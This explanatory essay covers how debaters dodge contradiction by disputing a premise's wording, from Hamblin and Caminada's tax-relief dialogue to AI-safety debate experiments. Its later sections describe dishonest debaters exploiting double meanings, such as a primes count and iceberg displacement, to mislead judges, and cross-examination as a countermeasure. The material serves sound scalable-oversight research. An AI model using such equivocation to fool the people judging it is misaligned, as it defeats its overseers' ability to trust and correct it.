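# How a debater can avoid being bound by a premise by disputing its wording

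## How does an attacker win a debate by contradiction, and why does wording matter?

Refutation by contradiction is a way of winning a debate using the opponent's own statements. The defender holds a thesis and answers questions. The attacker puts statements to the defender one at a time, collects those the defender accepts (the concessions), and then shows that the concessions and the thesis cannot all be true. The attacker does not have to prove anything about the subject. Socrates uses this method, called *elenchus* in Greek, in Plato's dialogues. Lawyers use it on hostile witnesses, and interviewers use it on politicians.

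An attacker wins by contradiction when the defender's concessions contradict each other, so the attack depends on how those concessions are worded. The defender may avoid contradiction by declining a premise as worded, accepting only a weaker version, or replying that the two sides merely use a word differently. Such a reply is sometimes an evasion and sometimes correct. The problem is old in philosophy, and it has recently become a practical one for researchers who want to use debate to supervise AI systems.

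### Debate as a way to supervise AI

People train AI systems partly by judging their outputs, and this stops working once the outputs are too complicated for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game as a remedy. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either agent, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other agent loses. The proposal rests on the hope that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical claim that could fail in any particular setting.

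The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose, not every consideration for and against the two places. This gives the judge less to consider, but it requires the debaters to stick to that line. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii instead of raising the passport, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

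Irving and colleagues also measured how much it helps a judge when a liar has to commit to a claim. In a small experiment, two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that saw nothing else. One agent argued for the true digit and the other lied. With six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents picked the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. It was only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could then change the lie during play. With four pixels the gap was wider, with 85.2% accuracy when the liar had to commit and 59.7% when it did not. This is decent evidence that holding a debater to a claim helps the honest side, but the claims were digits, and a debater who has said "eight"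 cannot later claim to have meant it in a looser sense.

Debates in ordinary language have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of a strong language model about unfamiliar technologies. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not increase it. When weaker AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

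How the judge uses the debaters' statements seems to matter a good deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second model criticised it before a weaker judge. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's statements instead of taking them as testimony. The researchers point out that five combinations is a small sample.

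A contradiction looks like ideal evidence for such a judge. A judge who knows nothing about public finance cannot tell whether a tax cut will cause a deficit, but can see that a debater has both asserted and denied something. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an account of experiments with human debaters, attributes to the 2018 proposal a rule that the judge should automatically vote against anyone caught in a lie. An attacker who extracts a contradiction has come close to catching the defender in a lie, since at least one of the two statements must be false. The judge then only has to check whether the defender really said both.

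### Commitments and the commitment store

To check that, someone has to keep a record. The standard account of this record comes from Charles Hamblin, a philosopher and early computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. Hamblin was looking for a standard of good argument. According to *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010), he first considered whether the premises must be true, then whether the parties must know them to be true. He found problems with both and turned to premises that the parties accept. He observed that people often argue from premises they don't know to be true.

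*Editors' Introduction* (Walton and Johnson, 2011), which opens a journal issue on Hamblin, defines a commitment as a proposition that someone has gone on record as accepting. Each party to a dialogue has a set of commitments, called a commitment store, and each move in the dialogue can add to the set or remove something from it. Other theories of rational argument start from beliefs and desires, which are private. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) also treats a commitment as something one infers from what a person says and does in the exchange, rather than as a state of mind. A defender who makes a concession has therefore made it even if they privately doubt it, and privately believing something isn't enough to concede it.

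The store need not be consistent, and it does not automatically include everything that follows from its contents. The attacker must therefore add each consequence by getting the defender to accept it.

A move can add more to the store than the speaker notices. Walton discusses the old trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your taxes?" A plain "yes" adds the question's presupposition, that the person used to cheat, to the store. Walton considers the question reasonable if the person admitted to cheating earlier in the same dialogue, because the store then already contains the presupposition. If not, the person may insist on first answering whether they ever cheated.

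### The tax-relief dialogue

The clearest worked example of a refutation by contradiction comes from two papers by Martin Caminada on how to formalise what Socrates does. In them, the attacker characteristically uses a "but then..." argument to show that a defender who holds one claim also holds another. The wording below follows *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, and the record of the store follows *A formal account of Socratic-style argumentation* (2006).

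| Move | Defender's commitment store afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The defender claims that next year will bring a durable tax relief. | relief |
| The attacker asks whether a tax relief, in the present economy, does not produce a budget deficit. | relief |
| The defender agrees. | relief, deficit |
| The attacker asks whether a budget deficit does not result in a fine from the European Union. | relief, deficit |
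| The defender agrees, unhappily. | relief, deficit, fine |
| The attacker remarks that a fine would leave no room for a truly durable tax relief. | relief, deficit, fine |
| The defender agrees. | relief, deficit, fine, no relief |

The last line holds both "relief" and "no relief", and the attacker has won.

The attacker's own moves leave the defender's store unchanged. Asking "but then won't there be a deficit?" does not commit the defender to a deficit, since the defender may have an answer. It also does not add "deficit" to the attacker's store, since the attacker may think there won't be one. In Caminada's analysis, the attacker instead becomes committed to the claim that the defender is committed to a deficit. He writes this as $C_O(C_P(\text{deficit}))$, where $C_O$ stands for the attacker's commitments and $C_P$ for the defender's. The attacker therefore finishes the dialogue without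 contradicting anything or taking a view on taxes.

The steps are also weaker than steps in a proof. Caminada separates strict rules, which hold without exception, from defeasible rules, which hold only normally. "A deficit brings a fine" is defeasible. A chain of such rules can fail wherever one turns out to have an exception, but no single step looks worth resisting at the time. Walton notes that arguing by small steps, each very close to the last, is particularly hard to resist.

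A contradiction also does not show which of the four statements is false, so the defender might keep the statement about the relief and withdraw the one about the fine. The rules for withdrawing commitments determine whether the defender may do this and any penalty for it.

### "Why?" and "but then..."

An attacker could instead have asked the defender for reasons. In Caminada's first version of the dialogue, the attacker asks why there will be a tax relief and is convinced when the defender answers that the politicians promised one. The defender has to find a path backwards from the thesis to something that supports it, whereas with "But then..." the attacker has to find a path forwards from the thesis to its consequences. A successful chain of reasons starts from statements that both sides take to be true, and both sides end up accepting every statement in it. A successful chain of consequences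 ends in something false, and possibly only the defender has accepted any of its statements.

The two methods also assign the burden of proof differently. When the attacker asks "why?", the defender must support the claim, and the attacker can keep asking. When the attacker says "but then...", the burden is split. The attacker must show that the defender is committed to the consequence, and may lose the dialogue if the defender finds a way to avoid it, but it is up to the defender to find one. Caminada compares two ways of introducing the same conditional. If the attacker simply claims that a tax relief would cause a deficit, the attacker must argue for that claim. If the attacker says "but then there will be a deficit", the defender must either give an explicit reason why the rule does not apply in this case or accept the deficit.

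This gives the attacker a considerable advantage, which Caminada justifies by saying that the move suits rules both parties already accept in general. His example is two lawyers, who are both bound by the general principles of their jurisdiction. An attacker has less right to use the move against a stranger who shares fewer rules with them.

A third version of the dialogue shows the defender meeting the burden. The defender grants the deficit but says that a deficit does not necessarily lead to a fine. The attacker asks why not. France and Germany have deficits too, the defender answers, and the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against the interests of its dominant members. The attacker gives up the charge about the fine and, rather generously, concedes the tax relief as well. (Blocking one route to a contradiction does not show that the relief will come. Caminada adds that under rules which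 permit it the attacker could try another route.)

### The linking premise

In the third version, the defender disputes a fact about Europe. In the original dialogue, the defender could also avoid defeat without disputing any fact, by disputing the word "durable".

The defender's opening claim in the table is that next year will bring a *durable* tax relief, and the attacker's last step is that a fine leaves no room for a *truly durable* one. In the summary that Caminada places above the same dialogue, the claim is only that "we are going to get a tax-relief" next year. The 2006 paper states it without the adjective too. All these versions share one symbol, *tr*. For a paper about the structure of such arguments this is harmless. In a real debate it could decide the result. Suppose the defender had promised a tax relief next year and said nothing about how long it would last. The government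 could cut taxes, run a deficit, pay the fine and raise taxes again the year after. The defender can then accept every step in the table, including the last one, and the store contains:

- a tax relief next year
- a deficit
- a fine
- no durable tax relief

These statements are consistent, so to restore the contradiction the attacker needs another one, that by "a tax relief" the defender meant a durable one. This is a linking premise, a claim that what the defender said amounts to the premise the attacker needs.

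The dialogue has a second, smaller gap of the same sort. The defender says yes to a question about a general connection (does a tax relief produce a deficit?), but the store records a prediction (there will be a deficit). Someone who expects a tax relief and accepts the connection should normally accept the prediction, but the defender did not state it. Caminada's 2006 wording closes the gap because the attacker tells the defender outright that they implicitly hold that there will be a deficit, and the defender says yes to that. The record can also be too favourable to the defender. Saying that a deficit does not *necessarily* bring a fine is compatible with the attacker's rule, which was only about what normally happens. Only the point about France and Germany put the rule itself in doubt.

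Real disputes often depend on an unstated link between terms. Walton describes critics of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had proposed a much larger national health-care system. The critics said real conservatives should oppose government bureaucracy where the private sector can provide the service. Their argument linked "conservative" to "opposed to expanding government services". Defenders of the plan answered that theirs was a "progressive conservatism", which accepts the label but rejects the link. Walton thinks the apparent conflict was enough to put a burden of proof on the Foundation, though it could still reply, perhaps successfully.

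It is less clear who should carry the burden in general. A linking premise is a claim about what the defender holds, and on Caminada's account the attacker must justify it. But an attacker can present it as a rule that everyone already accepts ("a tax relief that vanishes in a year is no tax relief"), and then the defender must explain why it fails here. Who should fairly carry the burden depends on how settled the usage is, and the two sides may disagree about that too.

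People who run AI debates have had to deal with the same loose wording. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters opposing statements. To keep them from exploiting ambiguity, they also required each debater to argue in line with a broader stance, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft once flew commercially or that they never existed. Without this requirement, models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and appear to disagree only because they worded it differently. The judge can use the broader stance to interpret each narrow statement.

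Suppose the attacker can derive the negation of a thesis $T$ from premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The defender has stated a thesis $t$ and conceded $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each in their own words or in words they agreed to. The derivation applies to the defender's position only if $t$ amounts to $T$ and each $s_i$ amounts to the corresponding $p_i$. If the words are identical and keep the same sense throughout, the attacker has nothing more to show. Otherwise the attacker needs a premise linking the two wordings, and the defender can contest it like any other. The contradiction follows only if the defender accepted the statements as the derivation words them, or accepts that their own words amount to the same thing.

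## In what ways can a defender avoid accepting a premise as worded?

In the tax-relief dialogue the defender says yes to every question and loses. The attacker's derivation uses four statements, the thesis and three conditionals. With $R$ for a durable tax relief next year, $D$ for a budget deficit and $F$ for a fine, they are:

$$R, \qquad R \to D, \qquad D \to F, \qquad F \to \neg R$$

A defender who thinks one of the conditionals is false can deny it, as the defender who brought up France and Germany did. The five moves below do not deny the conditional outright.

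| Move | A reply in the tax-relief dialogue | What enters the defender's store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining the formulation | "I wouldn't say that a deficit results in a fine." | nothing |
| Substituting a rewording | "A deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine." | the reworded statement |
| Hedging | "A deficit probably results in a fine." | the weakened statement |
| Drawing a distinction | "A fine rules out a relief that households keep, but not one that stays in the tax code." | acceptance in one sense and denial in the other |
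| Calling the disagreement verbal | "We expect the same taxes, deficit and fine. You just don't call that durable." | a shared forecast, and the claim that only the word is in dispute |

Real replies often mix these moves, but they stop the derivation in different ways and at different prices.

### Declining the formulation

If the defender won't say that a deficit results in a fine, the store still holds only the relief and the deficit. The attacker doesn't have $D \to F$, so he cannot derive the fine. The defender has conceded almost nothing on the record and can later say anything about fines. The drawback is that the judge learns nothing from the reply and may take it for an evasion.

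Some rules don't let a defender dispute a premise's wording. Hamblin's formal dialogues, as described in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (Mackenzie, 2011), are an example. In the simplest case, the question "Is it the case that p?" permits three replies: "p", "not p" and "I'm not sure that p". A defender who objects to the wording has to choose one of these, and even "I'm not sure that p" is inaccurate, because it expresses doubt about p rather than an objection to how the question is worded.

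A defender can accept a question without answering it. Lascarides and Asher (2009), in *The Interpretation of Questions in Dialogue*, define accepting a question as committing oneself to the issue it raises. Someone who says "I don't know" has accepted the question, while someone who says "I won't answer" has rejected it. Acceptance can also be implicit. When one person asks "Can you meet in the morning?" and the other replies "How about eight thirty to ten?", the second person hasn't said yes or no but is clearly helping to settle the matter.

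Lascarides and Asher's formal account explains why accepting a question has to be separate from answering it. If the meaning of a yes/no question were just the set of its two answers, and accepting it meant accepting everything in the set, then anyone who accepted the question would contradict themselves. They instead treat a question as dividing the open possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. Accepting the question means adopting the division, and answering it means ruling out enough of the groups, so on this account nobody can answer a question without accepting it.

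In some apparent exceptions, the defender rejects a description but still supplies the information requested. Suppose the attacker calls a tax relief measure "this giveaway" and asks whether it will produce a deficit. The defender replies that it is no giveaway but that there will be a deficit. This is most naturally read as an answer to a different question, about the tax relief rather than a giveaway. The attacker shouldn't mind, because the derivation depends only on there being a deficit.

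A defender can also give a reply that sounds like an answer but neither answers the question nor openly refuses to. Lascarides and Asher discuss a press conference at which a reporter asked an aide to Senator Coleman why the senator wouldn't say whether someone else had bought suits for him. The aide said that the senator "has reported every gift he has ever received", and repeated this when pressed. His reply put a statement about gift reports on the record, but no statement about the suits and no refusal to answer. The reporter couldn't sensibly ask "Why?" to mean "Why are you refusing?", because the aide had only implied that he was refusing. The reporter had to object that this wasn't the question, and then ask outright whether it was correct that the senator's friend had not bought the suits.

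An attacker who gets this kind of reply must likewise make the refusal explicit before complaining about it. A defender with an honest objection to the wording can make this unnecessary by accepting the question and replying, "I don't know whether a fine will follow." This keeps $D \to F$ out of the commitment store but leaves the attacker free to argue for it.

### Rewording, and the regress of linking premises

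Suppose the attacker needs $q$, "a deficit results in a fine", and the defender accepts only $q'$, "a deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine". The attacker can't use $q'$ in the derivation without a linking premise:

$$q' \to q$$

Here the linking premise is in effect that the EU imposes fines whenever it is allowed to. The defender can reject this by arguing that the EU spares its dominant members. The derivation then stops at the fine, as it did when the defender declined the wording altogether. But the defender is now committed to $q'$, and the attacker may be able to use that. If the mere possibility of a fine would stop a prudent government from making a lasting tax cut, the attacker needs only the wording "allows" to make the argument.

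The defender can also reword the linking premise. If the attacker asks the defender to accept that Brussels fines whenever it may, the defender might accept only that Brussels *acts* whenever it may ($r'$). The attacker then needs a further premise that acting means fining, $r' \to (q' \to q)$, and the defender can reword that too.

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), gave the classic description of a regress like this. The Tortoise accepts two statements from Euclid:

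- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.

The Tortoise challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. It says it does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It accepts C as soon as Achilles asks, but still doesn't accept Z because it hasn't yet granted (D), that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. It grants D when asked, but then says it must also grant a further premise, (E), before accepting Z. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

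Similarly, an attacker in a debate who meets every refusal by asking for one more premise may never finish, because the store of premises grows without bringing the attacker closer to the conclusion.

But C is a different kind of premise from $q' \to q$. A and B already imply Z, so the argument was complete without C, and Achilles' mistake was to agree that he needed it. By contrast, "a deficit allows a fine" doesn't imply "a deficit results in a fine". The link between them is a claim about how Brussels behaves. It may well be false, so a defender who refuses it may be right.

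The Tortoise also grants every premise Achilles asks for and refuses only the conclusion, whereas a defender who rewords a premise is refusing the original premise. Once the defender has accepted both $q'$ and $q' \to q$, with the words in the same senses, the attacker needs no further premise. A defender who still won't accept $q$ is behaving like the Tortoise, and rules of dialogue can forbid this. On Mackenzie's account, someone who has agreed to a set of statements may not deny or question what follows from them, and must agree to it if asked, though they may withdraw one of the statements. Caminada describes a move called "resolve" in a dialogue system of Mackenzie's, which applies when a debater is committed to $p$ and to "if $p$ then $q$" but still asks "why $q$?". The opponent can then confront them with the inference itself, as Achilles should have done instead of writing down another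 premise.

The regress in a debate comes from repeated rewording, and no rule of logic determines when it must end. It probably ends sooner than Carroll's, because each rewording commits the defender to another claim about the subject, which the judge can find implausible.

### How much doubt does a hedge have to express?

A defender can hedge by accepting each statement with some doubt. This blocks the derivation without rejecting any particular step, provided the doubts are large enough for the defender to hold all the statements consistently.

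Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives the rule that answers this, and credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first seeing its importance. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. The uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that imply it. Someone who gives two premises 99% each must therefore give their conclusion at least 98%. A contradiction has probability zero, so its uncertainty is 1. If the statements $p_1, \dots, p_n$ together imply a contradiction, then

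$$u(p_1) + \dots + u(p_n) \ge 1$$

If a defender holds each of the four tax-relief statements with confidence 0.8, the doubts are 0.2 each and sum to 0.8, which is too little for these confidences to be consistent. The three conditionals alone imply that there will be no durable relief. At 0.8 each, they require a confidence of at least 0.4 in "no relief", but the defender's 0.8 confidence in relief leaves only 0.2.

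With confidence 0.75 in each statement the doubts sum to exactly 1, and the position is coherent. The defender could think four futures equally likely:

- no relief, no deficit and no fine
- a relief without a deficit or a fine
- a relief and a deficit, but no fine
- a relief, a deficit and a fine

In each of the four futures, a different one of the four statements is false, so each statement is true in three of them. The deficit then has a probability of 0.5 and the fine 0.25, although the defender agreed to every step with the same confidence. Hedging therefore makes each successive conclusion less likely, but it also leaves the thesis only 75% likely. A defender who wants to keep the thesis certain must put all the doubt into the three conditionals, whose average confidence can then be at most two-thirds.

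If the defender asks why confidence should obey such rules, Edgington answers with an example about bets. Someone thinks each of three horses has an even chance of winning a race that exactly one of them will win. For each horse, they accept a bet that gains £12 if it wins and loses £10 if it doesn't. They lose £8 whichever horse wins. A defender who is 0.8 confident in each of the four statements faces the same problem. A bet that gains £3 if a statement is true and loses £10 if it is false looks favourable to them, since 0.8 × 3 is more than 0.2 × 10. But at most three of the four statements can be true, so taking the bet on all four loses at least £1. If their confidence in each statement were 0.75, they would turn the bets down.

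One shouldn't make too much of the difference between 0.8 and 0.75. Edgington warns that people's degrees of belief are rarely that precise, and that a result that depends on small numerical differences may not mean much. A defender who says "about 80%" four times is only slightly inconsistent, while one who says 95% four times is clearly so.

For $n$ statements held with equal confidence $c$, the condition becomes

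$$n(1-c) \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{n}$$

Doubts that sum to 1 are enough for coherence if the contradiction needs every one of the statements. With ten statements, the defender can be 90% confident of each, and with a hundred, 99%. The lottery paradox, which Edgington also discusses, is the extreme case. Someone can be certain that one of a million tickets will win and still think each ticket will almost certainly lose. The doubt that a given ticket will lose is one in a million, and these doubts sum to 1.

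Long derivations are therefore weak against a defender who hedges a little at every step. Small steps are hard to resist one at a time, as Walton noted, but doubts too small to mention at any one step may together be enough to leave the conclusion in doubt. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that, in general, if an inference needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of theirs. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, discuss a related result that in several common forms of argument, adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

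Adams and Levine consider redundancy as a remedy, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on every premise. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" is unsafe because a single wrong answer could make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, even if errors tend to occur together.

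An attacker can try to build this kind of slack into a case, but adding a second chain that leads to the contradiction may not be enough. Suppose the second chain also has three conditionals and runs from the relief through higher interest rates. The defender can still give every statement a probability of 0.75 by supposing that both chains fail in the same futures. The second chain helps the attacker only if the attacker can show that the doubts about it are separate from the doubts about the fine.

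All of this simplifies by treating the conditionals as *material*, which means that "if there is a relief there will be a deficit" counts as false only if there is a relief and no deficit. Adams (1965) warns in *The Logic of Conditionals* that the standard treatment of conditionals in propositional logic can lead to fallacies. In ordinary speech, confidence in the conditional is closer to the probability of a deficit *given* a relief.

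This reading makes things harder for the defender. The probability of a deficit given a relief is never higher than the probability of the material conditional, so the confidences that were incoherent before remain incoherent. Some that were coherent no longer are, including 0.75 for each of the four:

1. The relief has a probability of 0.75, and a deficit given a relief also has 0.75, so the deficit has at least 0.5625.
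2. A fine given a deficit has 0.75, so the fine has at least 0.42.
3. "No relief" has 0.25 in total and must make up three-quarters of the cases with a fine, so the fine has at most 0.33.

On this reading the defender has to come down to a confidence of about 0.66 in each statement.

### Hedges without numbers

These calculations don't work if the defender says only "probably". If that means only "more likely than not", the defender can say it of all four statements and be coherent on either reading, since any confidence between 0.5 and 0.66 will do. The attacker's best response is to ask how probable. A rough minimum, such as "at least 80%", is enough to run the test. A defender who won't give one avoids the test, but leaves the judge with little idea of how much they have conceded.

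"Usually" is a different hedge from "probably". Edgington points out that someone can believe going to a certain shop is usually quicker while being sure it won't be quicker this time. Similarly, a defender who accepts that deficits usually lead to fines hasn't assigned any probability to a fine next year.

Whether answering "usually" keeps the defender from being bound by a premise depends on the rules of the debate. In Caminada's dialogue, the attacker's rules are already meant to hold only normally, so a defender who answers "normally, yes" has accepted the rule as the attacker meant it. To avoid being bound, the defender must also give a reason why the rule doesn't apply this time. Caminada takes an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, and what looks red is normally red. Then someone reports that a red light is shining on it. The report doesn't show that the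 object isn't red, but how it looks is no longer a reason to think that it is. Under these rules, a defender who says "usually" but can't give a reason of this kind is still committed to the fine.

### Drawing a distinction

The defender's thesis is that the tax relief will be *durable*, and the attacker's last premise is that a fine would rule this out ($F \to \neg R$). The defender can reply that "durable" has two senses. Relief is durable in law if the lower rate stays in the tax code, and durable in effect if households keep the money. If the government pays the fine by raising other taxes, the relief lasts in law but not in effect. The defender therefore accepts the premise for durability in effect and denies it for durability in law.

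The store then commits the defender to a deficit, a fine and no relief that is durable in effect. The contradiction fails at the last step if the thesis is about durability in law, but the defender has to say that it is. If the thesis was about what households keep, the half of the premise that the defender accepted is enough for the attacker to complete the contradiction. The distinction therefore helps only a defender whose thesis is still worth defending in the sense that survives. Here, that sense is "the rate will stay in the tax code while your other taxes go up", which is much less attractive than the original promise.

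A distinction is more informative than a rewording because it commits the defender to a position on both senses of "durable". A defender who accepts only "a fine rules out a relief that is durable in effect" leaves the other sense open. The attacker may still object that nobody means "durable in law" when they promise voters a durable tax relief. This objection is another linking premise, connecting the thesis as the defender now explains it to the thesis as the audience heard it.

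### Calling the disagreement verbal

The defender can go further and say that the two sides don't disagree about taxes. Both expect the government to cut the rate, run a deficit, pay a fine and raise the rate again after two years, but only the defender calls two years of lower taxes durable. The derivation then fails where it did for the distinction, because the $R$ in the thesis and the $\neg R$ in the last premise use "durable" in different senses and so don't contradict each other.

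A defender who draws a distinction is still arguing for a thesis about taxes, but one who calls the dispute verbal is making a claim about the debate itself, that the two sides differ only over a word. *Metadialogues* (2002), a conference paper on argument, uses the term *metadialogue* for a dialogue about another dialogue. When the parties disagree over whether a move was correct, they can try to settle that question in a separate dialogue before returning to the first. This delays the derivation, so a defender who is losing has a motive to start a dispute about words even if the objection has no merit.

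To use this move honestly, the defender has to show that the sides agree on everything except the word, which means openly stating the whole forecast, including the fine and the later tax rise. The defender also gives up the claim that the attacker is wrong about taxes. This may well concede the debate if the judge is supposed to decide whether households will be better off in five years. The sides may also disagree about more than the word. If the attacker expects the higher rate back within a year and the defender expects the lower one to last for ten, they disagree about what the government will do, and the defender still has to answer the premise.

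## What happened when dishonest debaters exploited wording in AI debate experiments?

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people to see whether the game that Irving and colleagues had proposed would favour honest players. Its main researchers included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the proposal. Debaters who knew physics well stood in for highly capable AI systems. One argued honestly for the correct answer to a physics problem, while the other defended a clearly worse answer however they liked. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading the debate for at most ten minutes.

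The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judges had to find such problems hard, so the screening test described in Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report, *Debate update*, admitted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

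Each debater argued for an answer. In the exchanges below, the dishonest debater is the defender and the honest one is the attacker, who tries to show that the defender's statements are inconsistent.

### Free-text debates

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they wanted, in statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, and the judge soon lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In one debate, the dishonest debater avoided a question by pretending not to know what it meant and adding a question of their own. This gained them time and a chance to change the subject. It is the same move as disputing a premise's wording, but without an honest objection to it.

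Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to break a problem down. They could break it down wrongly and then fill in claims that were each true, so the honest debater had to criticise their opponent's breakdown.

Barnes doubts that a more careful reader would have solved this. In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, she described a listener who hears two physicists each say that the other's argument has a flaw. If the listener doesn't understand the problem, they can't work out which flaw to pursue by reading closely.

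Barnes also told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. People tried to win by any strategy they could find, and the team changed the rules when dishonest strategies worked. The team had started with statistical comparisons but dropped them, partly because working without them was faster. The work is good evidence that certain tactics can succeed against intelligent judges, but it doesn't show how often they would.

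### Why stricter formats exposed more ambiguity

To prevent evasion, the team gave the debates a structure. Both debaters state an answer and supporting claims at the same time, and each can object to the other's claims. They then choose one disputed claim, and the next round is only about that claim. The judge decides the debate on the final round, which should be about something small. To stop a dishonest debater from steering towards irrelevant claims forever, a later version deducted a little from a debater's score for choosing the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can regain the lost score by reaching it.

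Barnes considered an even stricter rule, under which debaters would write down every claim they might want to use and could then argue only by referring to that list. She told Filan that she gave this up as intractable, because nobody can write down everything they might need against an opponent who is looking for gaps.

These formats made it harder to dodge a claim, but they didn't settle what the claim meant. When the team tried to hold a dishonest debater to a specific statement, the debater could often interpret it however suited the current argument. Debaters had only 250 characters to describe a concept that was new to the judge, and debating a claim by itself removed the surrounding argument that might have made its meaning clear. Judges couldn't vote against everyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

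The basic trick uses a claim $X$ with two meanings. The first, $X_1$, is true but doesn't imply the conclusion $Y$, while the second, $X_2$, implies $Y$ but is false. The defender argues that $X$ is true and implies $Y$. The defender then says they meant $X_1$ if the attacker challenges the truth of $X$, or $X_2$ if the attacker challenges the step to $Y$.

In a simple case, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They support this by saying that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. This exploits the ambiguity over whether "between" includes 5, which is counted in both ranges.

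One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that water would spill over once the air escaped, because the iceberg's displacement would increase. Suppose that 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air lie below the waterline. When the air escapes, the ice settles until 90 litres of ice lie below it. The ice now displaces 90 litres of water instead of 80, but the ice and air together already displaced 90 litres, so the water level doesn't change.

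| Ambiguous claim | Reading | Is it true? | Does it support the conclusion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There are two primes between 5 and 10. | 5 counts | yes, 5 and 7 | no, since the total then includes 5 twice |
| There are two primes between 5 and 10. | 5 doesn't count | no, only 7 | yes |
| The iceberg's displacement increases. | the ice only | yes | no, since the water level depends on the total |
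| The iceberg's displacement increases. | the ice and the air | no | yes |

An attacker who notices two readings can ask which one the defender means before deciding what to challenge. That is enough for the primes, but not when a term has more readings than the debaters can sort out in the space the judge will read. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can mean the volume of ice under water or the displacement caused by the ice's weight, and it can include displaced air as well as water. After each clarification, the defender may still have two readings to choose from. The attacker can instead try to explain to the judge that the meaning has shifted between rounds, but the team found that this didn't work reliably.

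### Cross-examination of a copy

The defender can exploit a double meaning because they choose the meaning after seeing the attack. Cross-examination removes this advantage:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as they were at that moment.
2. The debate goes on, and the debaters choose which claim to argue about next.
3. The attacker asks the saved copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate has moved to, so it can't tell which meaning would help.
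4. The attacker uses the answer to decide what to challenge, and may quote it to the judge.

Barnes explained the principle to Filan by defining a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. The attacker can then document the linking premise, that the defender meant a particular thing by those words.

In the iceberg debate, the attacker asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the attacker lets the claim stand and attacks the step from it to the spilling water. If the copy says both, the attacker attacks the claim itself, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water. The copy may also refuse to answer or say that neither reading is right. The team hoped that the attacker could then rephrase the question to address the objection and,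 if that failed, quote the reply to show the judge that the defender was evading the question.

A dishonest debater could try to answer at random. The attacker then asks several copies of the debater the same question and shows the judge that the answers conflict. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when someone quotes an answer.

The team could not copy its human debaters, so it looked for substitutes. One was backtracking, in which the debate returned to the point where the disputed term first appeared if an answer surprised the attacker. The defender then settled on a meaning, and the two continued from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. The other substitute was to have a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer for the defender. The team had not tried this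 version when it first described it. The researchers said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but the people they tested it on knew what had happened since they made the statement, and a saved copy would not.

### What does a refusal cost the defender?

The team also had an answer to debaters who evade questions. Suppose the attacker asks whether $C$ is true, and the defender replies that the claim is badly framed and that it isn't really correct to call it true or false. The attacker can show that reply to the judge, so the defender shouldn't then be able to use $C$ to advance their own argument.

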